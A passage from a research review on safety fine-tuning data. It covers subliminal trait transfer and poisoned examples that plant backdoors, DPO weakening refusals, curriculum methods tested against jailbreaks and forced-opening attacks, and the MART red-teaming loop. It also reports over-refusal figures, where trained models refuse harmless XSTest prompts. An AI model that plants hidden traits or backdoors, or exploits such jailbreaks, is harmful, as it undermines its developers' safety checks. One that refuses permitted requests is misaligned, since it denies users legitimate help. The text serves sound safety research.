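The last 3,000 pairs had failed the original quality filter, yet the average rose by 0.7 points when the team added them. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of that gain is chance, but an increase is consistent with the coverage results of Pandia and colleagues.

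A training set as a whole can also have a stranger effect, called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and others first reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model is instructed to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the remaining examples, none of which would look wrong to a human reader. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats much more often than it did before training.

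Researchers still disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is a fragile artefact. They found that it depended on details of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one set-up, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

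In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute the main point, showing that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. They produced it in a small model, Pythia-160M, while training all its parameters. They also produced it between models with different starting weights or architectures, though that transfer was usually weak. Among students that beat every control run, the median rise in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 when they differed in both starting weights and the order of the pretraining data.

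In one experiment, they counted how often the teacher used each number, then replaced every number in another model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The numbers no longer depended on the prompt or on each other, but students trained on the new lists still acquired 40–92% of the original preference. In these models, much of the signal for the trait was therefore in the number frequencies across the whole dataset, which inspecting individual lists would not reveal. In OLMo, a larger family of models, only 5–36% of the effect survived.

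A teacher model can also pass on a trait without writing any data, through the selection of preference pairs, which are very different from number lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which scores existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher instructed to have a bias, then keeps the best matches. The method resembles ordinary curation with an outside model, such as keeping the pairs on which a reward model agrees with the label. The experiments used deliberately biased teachers, so they don't show whether ordinary reward models pass on unwanted traits in this way.

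Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by Xiangyu Qi and others that even modest fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety, including when the user doesn't intend it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting examples are added. Auditing or filtering data in isolation may therefore miss the danger.

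Better scores for single examples may still catch some of this. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, biased a teacher model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and found that the gradients of the resulting data correlated with that vector. An auditor could look for such a correlation, but would first need to know which trait to look for. The more general check is to train one model on the final selection and another on a random selection of the same size, then compare how they behave, including on subjects the data never mentions.

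## Why can training on two similar responses weaken refusals?

Training on a preference pair can weaken refusals even when the pair's label is right. For example, if a model refuses a dangerous request in two slightly different ways and a judge picks the more polite refusal, DPO training on that pair can make the model less likely to refuse at all.

Training on two similar responses can weaken refusals because the implicit reward margin m depends only on the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −20 to −26 and that of the rejected one from −21 to −37. With β at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.1 × (−6 + 16) = 1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the model is now about 400 times less likely to write the chosen response. Because the probabilities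 of all possible responses add up to one, other responses must have gained the probability these two lost, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### How preferring "No" can raise "Yes"

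They started with the smallest possible case. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts per model. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs:

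| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes at first, then other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | mostly "no", in a few runs "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | mostly Sure, in some early runs No, Never or Maybe |

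In the second row, training OLMo to prefer No over Never had raised the probability of Yes by 0.40 on average by the fifth step. The reversal was temporary. By step 25, Yes was no longer among the three tokens whose probability had risen most, and "no" with a space in front of it, a separate token, had gained 0.90. In Gemma's No-over-Never runs and Llama's Sure-over-Yes runs, the chosen token's probability ended well above its starting value.

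A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of two lists of numbers (it multiplies the matching entries and adds the results). One list is the hidden embedding, the network's summary of the text so far, and the other belongs to the token. To widen the lead of "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two lists share, which is mostly that both words are denials.

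In an invented example, two numbers represent each word, the first for how negative it is and the second for how ordinary it is as a reply. The training step moves in the direction (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), toward words that are less negative and more ordinary.

| Token | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
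| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"No" has gone from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 126 times as likely. DPO optimizes only for this increase, and the model now answers "Yes".

Real token lists are much longer, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in them. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the part of the direction along No's own list was 0.16 long, and the part at right angles to it was 3.14 long. The part at right angles was longer in all six combinations of model and preference they measured.

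The example leaves out that training also changes the tokens' lists, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, this probability can't fall.

### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, the same idea applies to gradients. Write g(chosen) and g(rejected) for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation, a DPO step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

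g(chosen)·g(chosen) − g(chosen)·g(rejected)

The first term is how much training toward the chosen response raises that response's probability. The second is how much training away from the rejected response lowers it, because the two responses depend on the model's parameters in similar ways. If the second is larger, the chosen response becomes less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

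Full gradients are enormous, so Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same shape from hidden embeddings. They call it centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = (sum of chosen embeddings) · (sum of rejected embeddings) − ‖sum of chosen embeddings‖²

Each sum adds the hidden embeddings the model uses to predict the tokens of that response. A higher score means more similar responses and a greater risk of displacement. If the chosen sum is (3, 1), a rejected sum of (2, 2) gives a score of 8 − 10 = −2, and a rejected sum of (−1, 3) gives 0 − 10 = −10.

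CHES simplifies the full theory, in which each inner product of two embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because, on average, over 69% were positive in the models and datasets they checked. The score rises with the length of the rejected response because nearly all the inner products are positive in current models. For filtering, they therefore used a length-normalised version, which replaces each sum with an average over tokens.

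To test the score, they ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity failed to predict this: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of only the last hidden embedding of each response.

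Like validation loss, CHES depends on the learner, but it measures how similarly the model represents two responses, not whether they are equally good. Pang and colleagues suggest that pairs with a small rating gap harm DPO because near-identical responses cause displacement. But when they measured the distance between responses with a separate embedding model, responses in pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to be further apart. They blame the embedding model for this result. If the measurement is right, though, the pairs that are hard because their rating gap is small are mostly not the similar ones, and something else explains the harm.

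### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse more often. They took 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and used 85% of them (about 370) for training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both or neither of the responses were refusals, a small reward model picked the better one.

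Both models already refused most of these prompts, so for over 70% of them both responses were refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

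Label errors don't explain this result, since breaking the ties at random gave much the same outcome. Old responses from another model don't explain it either, because each model had written its own responses.

Three remedies stopped DPO from lowering the refusal rate. The first was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, mostly pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, which raised the refusal rate. The second was to add a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. This also raised the rate, but by less. The third was to use a different dataset, in which people had labelled one response to each prompt as a refusal and the other as compliance.

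The filter's success is harder to interpret than the failure it fixed, because the filter also reduced the amount of training. It kept 5% of 370 pairs, or about 18. With a batch size of 32, one pass over them is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set. No run used 18 random pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing certain pairs from the effect of training less. The filter still worked when it kept 15% of the data, about 55 pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when it kept more. A developer who has the judge's labels could skip CHES and keep the pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

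Razin and colleagues also trained aggressively. They tried five learning rates and used the largest one at which the loss still fell, which was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the models' own responses. That is five times the rate they used for the human-labelled data, so the difference in results between the two datasets is partly due to the learning rate. They trained for only a dozen updates, so we can't tell whether the harm would have passed with more training, as it did with the single tokens. They also measured refusals only on harmful prompts, so some of the gain from the remedies could be over-refusal.

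None of this explains away the main result. The models were trained only on preferences about how to refuse, which never ranked compliance above refusal, yet they became much more likely to comply.

### Why an image classifier can use close negatives

An image classifier divides all its probability among a short, fixed list of labels, so none can go to an unlisted answer. Its loss can fall only if the correct label's probability rises. If a picture of a wolf looks like a husky, training on it moves probability from "husky" to "wolf".

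Face recognition is closer to DPO because its loss also depends on a difference, here between two distances. But a face recogniser only compares distances, so its answer is still correct if both photographs drift away from the anchor, as long as the one of the same person stays closer. Even so, FaceNet's training still needed semi-hard negatives to avoid collapse. A reward model also only has to rank responses, so falling probabilities don't matter there.

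A text generator samples from the whole distribution over possible responses, so ranking two refusals correctly helps very little if the model now rarely writes either of them.

DPO's weighting may make this worse. When the gradients of a pair's two responses nearly cancel, the pair's margin grows slowly, so its weight stays near its starting value of 0.50 while easier pairs contribute less and less to the updates.

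### When a similar rejected response helps

Several methods, including hard preference sampling, deliberately choose rejected responses that resemble the chosen one or come close to it in quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues for this. A model can learn from many accidental differences, such as length or tone, when two responses differ in many ways, so a pair that differs in only one respect gives a clearer lesson.

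The two-entry example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose the chosen token is still No, at (2, 1), but the rejected token is Yes, at (−2, 1). Both are equally ordinary replies, so their second entries are the same and cancel. The direction is now (4, 0), which raises the scores of No and Never and lowers that of Yes. Similarity does harm when the responses share the behaviour the developer wants, as two refusals do, but much less when they share topic and style and differ in whether they comply.

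Minimal edits still carry some risk. *A Common Pitfall* derives conditions under which the chosen token gains probability where two responses diverge, but the tokens after it lose probability. *Anchored Preference Optimization* argues that training has to account for how good each response is, as well as which one is better. It notes that a model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses.

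Two later papers on general preference data treat closeness as less important. *AIR* (2025) compared three groups of response pairs, whose scores from a language-model judge differed by 1, by 2 or 3, or by at least 4, and found that training on the middle group produced the best models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that a larger contrast helps mainly because the chosen response then tends to be better.

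Outside refusals, filtering out similar pairs may not help at all. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, chosen by CHES | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, chosen by CHES | 6.2 | 11.9 |
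| DPO on all pairs, with a supervised term | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Both remedies from the refusal experiment made the model worse here. They were baselines for the team's own method, MixDPO, so they may have been tuned less, and the smaller sets meant fewer updates. But the result fits what Razin and colleagues expected. A chat prompt has many good answers, so when one loses probability, another will often gain it, but the obvious alternative to a refusal is dangerous.

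### What has changed since 2024

Later experiments confirm that DPO can erode refusals, but they use a different set-up from the original. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two versions of a model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, refusals fell by 9.1 percentage points overall in one version and by 6.8 in the other, which had seen safety data late in pretraining. General preferences often favour helpful answers, which could lower refusals without any displacement.

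Training on preference pairs can also have the opposite effect and cause over-refusal. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used DPO on pairs built specifically to teach safety. The share of safe responses to WildChat prompts rose from 85.95% to 94.22%, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 91.84% to 80.67%.

The cause has become more disputed. A rival account begins with the squeezing effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described in 2024. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other methods that lower the probability of responses, including machine unlearning. Razin and colleagues object that in the simple linear model Ren and Sutherland studied, the chosen response never loses probability,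 because training also pushes its probability up, which cancels the squeezing effect.

The two accounts attribute the problem to different pairs. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an easy negative, because DPO doesn't reduce its weight enough. A filter that keeps only very distinct pairs would keep these pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to a third cause. In its experiments, one step on a single pair raised the chosen response as intended, but with many pairs, updates from one spilled over to related responses in others. A score computed for each pair separately can't detect this spillover. The overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) says only that similar pairs might contribute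 more than others.

Most of the recent fixes change the loss and leave the data alone:

- *SLIME* (2026) adds a term that rewards the chosen response's probability directly, and limits how far training can push down the tokens of the rejected one.
- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on rejected responses that are already improbable, and reports higher probabilities for chosen responses across several architectures and datasets.
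- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces SquaredPO. On about 93,000 pairs of summaries, many chosen responses had lost a great deal of probability after one pass of DPO, and SquaredPO kept the losses much smaller.

Keeping the chosen response probable is only part of what a safety team needs, so each of these methods would still have to pass a test like the one on SORRY-Bench.

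Displacement also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question, makes the correct ones more likely and makes the wrong ones less likely. For each mathematics question, they started from the original model, took one GRPO step on that question alone, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. On many questions, the correct answers barely gained probability or lost it. The smallest gains came when a wrong answer was nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format.

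Removing the penalty on wrong answers mostly fixed the probabilities, but it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues then tried reducing the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most resembled the correct ones, such as valid intermediate steps, which raised the average to 41.9. A 3-billion-parameter model improved more, from 33.9 to 36.3, but that gain is equivalent to about five more correct answers on one 40-question test.

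*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that in models that use search tools, the effect can build up until training collapses. It gives two conditions under which a correct response loses probability: the wrong responses are improbable, and their embeddings resemble those of correct ones. The first condition comes from the squeezing account and the second from the similarity account, so the two accounts may describe parts of the same process. These experiments used mathematics and search, where a program can check the answer, and they don't show whether reinforcement learning on refusals fails in the same way.

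## Does easy-first training make safety fine-tuning more robust?

Pairs that set a safe answer against an unsafe one avoid the problem of two similar refusals. After training on them, a model's refusals can still fail on kinds of request missing from the data, or when an attacker gets the model past the first few words of its reply. Kumar and colleagues tried to make refusals more robust by training on easy pairs first. Their method, Staged-Competence, combines a staged version of DPO with the competence schedule that Platanios and colleagues designed for translation.

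### Training in stages

*Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) presents Curri-DPO, a staged version of easy-first training designed for general helpfulness. Curri-DPO pairs the best of four answers to each prompt with each of the other three, then runs DPO once on each set of pairs, starting with the set that has the widest gap in quality. After each run, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

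Curri-DPO's win rate was up to 7.5% higher than ordinary DPO's. The ordinary run used only one pair per prompt, so some of the gain could come from Curri-DPO's extra pairs. However, Pattnaik and colleagues report that training on the same pairs was less effective when they weren't introduced in order.

*sDPO*, a paper from the same month on a similar method, included a more useful control. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 pairs from the OpenOrca dataset, reset the reference model, and continued with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. OpenOrca came first because the starting model ranked more of its pairs correctly. The final model averaged 74.31 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. The control, which kept the reset but split the data at random, averaged 72.56.

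The reset alone therefore did not help in that experiment, and the gain depended on which data came first. But the easy and hard stages used different datasets, so the result could reflect something about OpenOrca other than its difficulty. Also, about two thirds of the gain over the random split came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

### How Staged-Competence works

Curri-DPO shuffles the pairs within each stage. Kumar and colleagues order them there too:

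1. Rank all the training pairs from easy to hard by embedding margin, which measures how much closer the learner's own answer is to the safe response than to the unsafe one.
2. Split the ranking into three equal stages, with the easiest third first.
3. Begin each stage with its easiest 1% of pairs, and widen the pool on the square-root schedule until it covers the whole stage. Draw every batch at random from the current pool.
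4. At the end of each stage, copy the trained model into the reference model, then start the next stage.

The third step also changes how often the model sees each pair, because pairs that enter the pool late have fewer chances to come up. Let d be a pair's rank within its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The schedule implies that

expected draws of a pair = 2 × (1 − d) × the average number of draws

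Each stage lasts for the equivalent of five passes through its pairs, so the easiest pair comes up about ten times, the middle one five times, and one nine tenths of the way up the ranking once. The hardest pairs in each stage hardly appear, which makes the method partly a curriculum and partly a soft form of data pruning.

The fourth step makes the model and its reference identical again, which returns every implicit reward margin to zero and every weight to 0.50. If the first stage had already raised a second-stage pair's margin to 2, that pair would start the second stage with a weight of only 0.12 without the reset, about a quarter of the weight it has with the reset.

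Resetting the reference model also lets the model move further from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 once training has raised the chosen response's lead over the rejected one by 20 units of log-probability. If each of three stages pushes similar pairs that far from a fresh reference, the lead grows by 60 units. To allow the same growth at the same weight, an ordinary DPO run would need a β of about 0.033, which penalizes drift much less.

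### Results on unfamiliar requests and attacks

The main experiments used versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training other developers had removed. Kumar and colleagues used LoRA to train each model on about 7,400 pairs from their cleaned dataset, and repeated every run with three random seeds. All the methods took the same number of training steps, except that Staged-Competence ran for four passes per stage on Yi because five slightly lowered the quality of Yi's answers.

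On three sets of harmful requests from outside the training data, the average harmful response rate was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. Across five kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Staged-Competence did better under every attack on every model, though the smallest difference, on LLaMA under an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, was within one standard deviation. Three of the five attacks adapted to each model, but the team tried them on only 40 requests each.

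The true harmful response rates are probably higher for both methods, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, tends to miss harm. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 13 of every 100 answers it passed as safe were harmful. With the same error rate here, the true rates would be about 33% and 22%. But the sample included answers from the untrained models, which give harmful answers more often, so the real correction is probably smaller. Kumar and colleagues argue that the judge's errors understate their improvement. That holds if the judge misses the same share of each method's harmful answers. If instead the same share of the answers it passes as safe is harmful for each method, the improvement shrinks from 13.6 points to 11.7.

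The models didn't become safer by refusing everything, since their over-refusal rate on XSTest was at most 1.6% after ordinary DPO and at most 1.1% after Staged-Competence. XSTest may miss some over-refusal, however. On prompts in the harmful-request benchmarks that GPT-4o-mini classified as "other" or not clearly harmful, the harmful response rate fell from 51.8% to 32.1%, and some of that fall could be refusals of requests that a model should answer. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower with Staged-Competence.

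The improvement also reached subjects that were rare in training. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts:

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, DPO | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
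| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| All rare categories | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All common categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain was largest where training data was thinnest. The rate of harmful answers fell by 22.2 percentage points there and 12.1 in the other group, but both drops were about three quarters of the starting rate. The method seems to have reduced harmful answers generally, with no special advantage on rare subjects.

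### Which part does the work?

Three simpler methods each use part of Staged-Competence. One trains on the pairs in a fixed easy-to-hard order. Another widens a single pool over the whole dataset and never resets the reference model. The last adapts Curri-DPO, with three stages and resets but random order within each stage. The table gives each model's harmful response rate, averaged over the three benchmarks, and the success rate of the attack that forces the opening words of a harmful answer, averaged over the models:

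| Method | LLaMA | Qwen | Yi | Average | Forced-opening attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 | 45.3 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 40.8 |
| Widening pool only | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 33.2 |
| Stages with resets, shuffled inside | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 | 34.9 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 22.6 |

On Qwen, fixed order gave a 3.6-point improvement, which is small compared with the variation between seeds. Stages with resets did no better on plain harmful requests, but they cut the forced-opening attack's success rate from 60.0% to 43.0%. The widening pool halved the harmful response rate. But on LLaMA, fixed order did slightly better than either the pool or the resets. The full method did best on all three models.

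Fixed order did make the results on Qwen more consistent. On one benchmark, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 10.3 points with ordinary DPO to 2.9. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports something similar outside safety, for models that write neural network code. Random order reached about the same best scores as a curriculum at most steps but varied more, and once produced no working network in 15 attempts. In the safety experiments, though, the seed also determined the order of the examples. Fixing the order removes that source of variation, so the steadier results don't show that easy-first order is more stable than another fixed order.

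The widening pool's success on Qwen might come from the order of the pairs or from how rarely it draws the hard ones. Without stages, the easiest third of the dataset gets 56% of the draws and the hardest third gets 11%. Gao and colleagues improved general preference training by dropping hard pairs, and sorting the remaining ones added almost nothing. The pool's gains could likewise come mostly from drawing few hard pairs. A team could test this by drawing each pair exactly as often as the pool does but in shuffled order, much as Zhang and colleagues reshuffled their pretraining text. Drawing the hardest third less often can't explain the whole result, however, because Staged-Competence gives each third the same number of steps and still did better than the pool alone.

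The weaker tie to the starting model could explain much of the rest. After Staged-Competence, the average gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large as after ordinary DPO. But the share of test pairs ranked correctly rose by only 1.1 points on LLaMA (from 88.9% to 90.0%), 2.7 on Qwen and 1.7 on Yi. Staged-Competence had mostly widened the gap on pairs the models would already have ranked correctly.

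Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it fell by an average of 9.0 per token, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. This fits the better resistance to forced openings, since that attack supplies only the first 20 tokens. They describe the result as deeper alignment, but a model that has moved further from its starting point for any reason could show the same pattern.

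Other work on reference models makes this explanation plausible:

- *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that weakening the penalty generally improved AlpacaEval 2 scores, up to a point.
- Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference model during DPO without any curriculum. On general chat benchmarks, this raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama by 9.5 points over ordinary DPO.
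- *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that read images, uses resets precisely so that a distant reference doesn't hold the model back in later stages.

These studies don't settle the question for safety. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that their models scored better than DPO's even at the same distance from the starting model, so updating the reference may do more than loosen the penalty. Kim and colleagues found no gain from a reset when they split the data randomly, but that was a single experiment scored on multiple-choice questions.

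Resets also carry a risk. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort the model in one round, the distorted model becomes the next round's reference, and the error can grow. The drop in quality on Yi after five passes per stage, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation, may be an early sign of this.

Three controls would help to separate these explanations, and Kumar and colleagues report none of them:

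- **Random stages.** Divide the pairs among the stages at random, and keep the widening pool and the resets. If the results stay the same, the difficulty ranking isn't contributing.
- **Hard-first order.** Run the same stages in reverse. For mathematics, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* found that weaker models and harder tasks often did better with the hardest examples first.
- **A weaker penalty.** Run ordinary DPO with β at about 0.03. Every method in the comparison used 0.1.

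They compared one, three, five and seven stages only to choose a setting, with one run each on validation data. Their list of training settings also gives a learning rate but no schedule. If the rate decays during each run, a staged method may return to the full rate at the start of every stage, which would give later pairs more influence than in ordinary DPO.

The method as a whole clearly made these models safer than ordinary DPO did. Whether the easy-first order caused the improvement remains open.

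### Model size, less data and models that already refuse

Kumar and colleagues report that the advantage grows with model size. On Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate by 1.6, 13 and 29 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. The gap widened because ordinary DPO did worse on the larger models, while Staged-Competence's rate stayed between 2% and 8%. Each size had a single run, and one developer removed the safety training from the two smaller models while another did so for the largest, so the trend could reflect that difference as well as size.

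Single runs also vary a good deal. The 8-billion-parameter model in this comparison ended with a harmful response rate of 4.0%, but the same method averaged 13.3% in the main experiments.

The tests with less data are again single runs. Each figure is the average harmful response rate on the three benchmarks:

| Training | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3 | 46.0 |
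| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4 | 4.0 |

On both models, the curriculum with three quarters of the data beat ordinary DPO with all of it, but half the data was too little on Qwen. Without results for ordinary DPO on the smaller sets, it is hard to tell whether the curriculum makes better use of scarce data or is the stronger method at any size. LLaMA's results barely changed between 50% and 100% of the data, which suggests that its dataset contained many redundant examples.

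The results were less encouraging on a larger dataset of 45,175 pairs, which the team built from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers. Training on about 36,000 of these pairs with Staged-Competence lowered Qwen's harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but LLaMA's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. Ordinary DPO had brought LLaMA down to 22.2% on the cleaned dataset, which had about a fifth as many pairs, so the choice of data mattered far more here than the curriculum. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, because the trained models ranked only about 63% of its test pairs correctly, compared with about 89% for the cleaned data. The larger set also covered only 4,617 different prompts, with an average of nearly ten pairs each.

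Developers usually start from models that already refuse most harmful requests, and the gains on such models were small. On the original releases of the three models, the average harmful response rate was 2.1% after ordinary DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence, again with one run each. The largest change was from 6.7% to 3.8%, for LLaMA on one benchmark. The results for these models don't include jailbreaks, which would be a more informative test because plain harmful requests leave little room for improvement. It is also unknown whether the advantage would hold under full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's parameters.

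### Other ways of ordering safety training

The best evidence that training order itself can affect harmlessness comes from reward models. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers with known difficulty instead of scoring the difficulty of existing pairs. For the easiest pairs, they told a language model to write one good answer and one bad one. For medium pairs, they combined an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one. The hardest pairs were two ordinary answers, which a 70-billion-parameter model compared. They trained a reward model on these pairs in four stages, then used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

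GPT-4o compared the resulting model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won on harmlessness:

| Training of the reward model | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Same stages in random order | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Hard to easy | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Conventional method, ordinary answers only | 0.83 | 0.88 |

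This comparison keeps the pairs the same and changes only the order of the stages, unlike the safety experiments with DPO. The differences are also large for a test on 1,000 prompts. But no run shuffled all the pairs individually, as developers normally would. On LLaMA, stages in random order did slightly worse than the conventional method, so part of the easy-first advantage may come from avoiding a bad sequence. For example, a model that ends on pairs with obvious differences could lose some of its ability to judge close calls.

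The result may not carry over to DPO, because likelihood displacement is a problem for DPO but not for reward models. The harmlessness test also doesn't include jailbreaks or measure over-refusal.

The order of whole tasks can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes teaching models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they can't answer. When the models learned safety refusals first, they refused harmful requests reliably, but their general ability and the accuracy of their answers fell substantially. In the reverse order, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability. Neither kind is obviously easier, so difficulty scores wouldn't have helped choose the order.

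Safety training can also begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety measures entered a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens. Some models had them from the start, while others first trained on ordinary text that had passed a safety filter. Starting earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and seemed, if anything, to help. Developers therefore have little reason to hold safety data back until a model has learnt the basics, at least for the sake of its general ability.

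## Does training on a model's own failures make it safer?

Staged-Competence only rearranges an existing set of pairs, while red-teaming adds new examples. People or other language models write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and developers then train the model to respond better to the prompts that succeed. This is hard example mining, except that the hard examples have to be written first.

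### One loop, step by step

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated the loop for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with almost no safety training. They wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand and set some aside for testing. With the rest they trained a second language model, the attacker, to turn one harmful prompt into another of the same kind. Each round then has five steps:

1. The attacker writes new prompts that resemble its earlier successes.
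2. The target model answers them.
3. One reward model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness.
4. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
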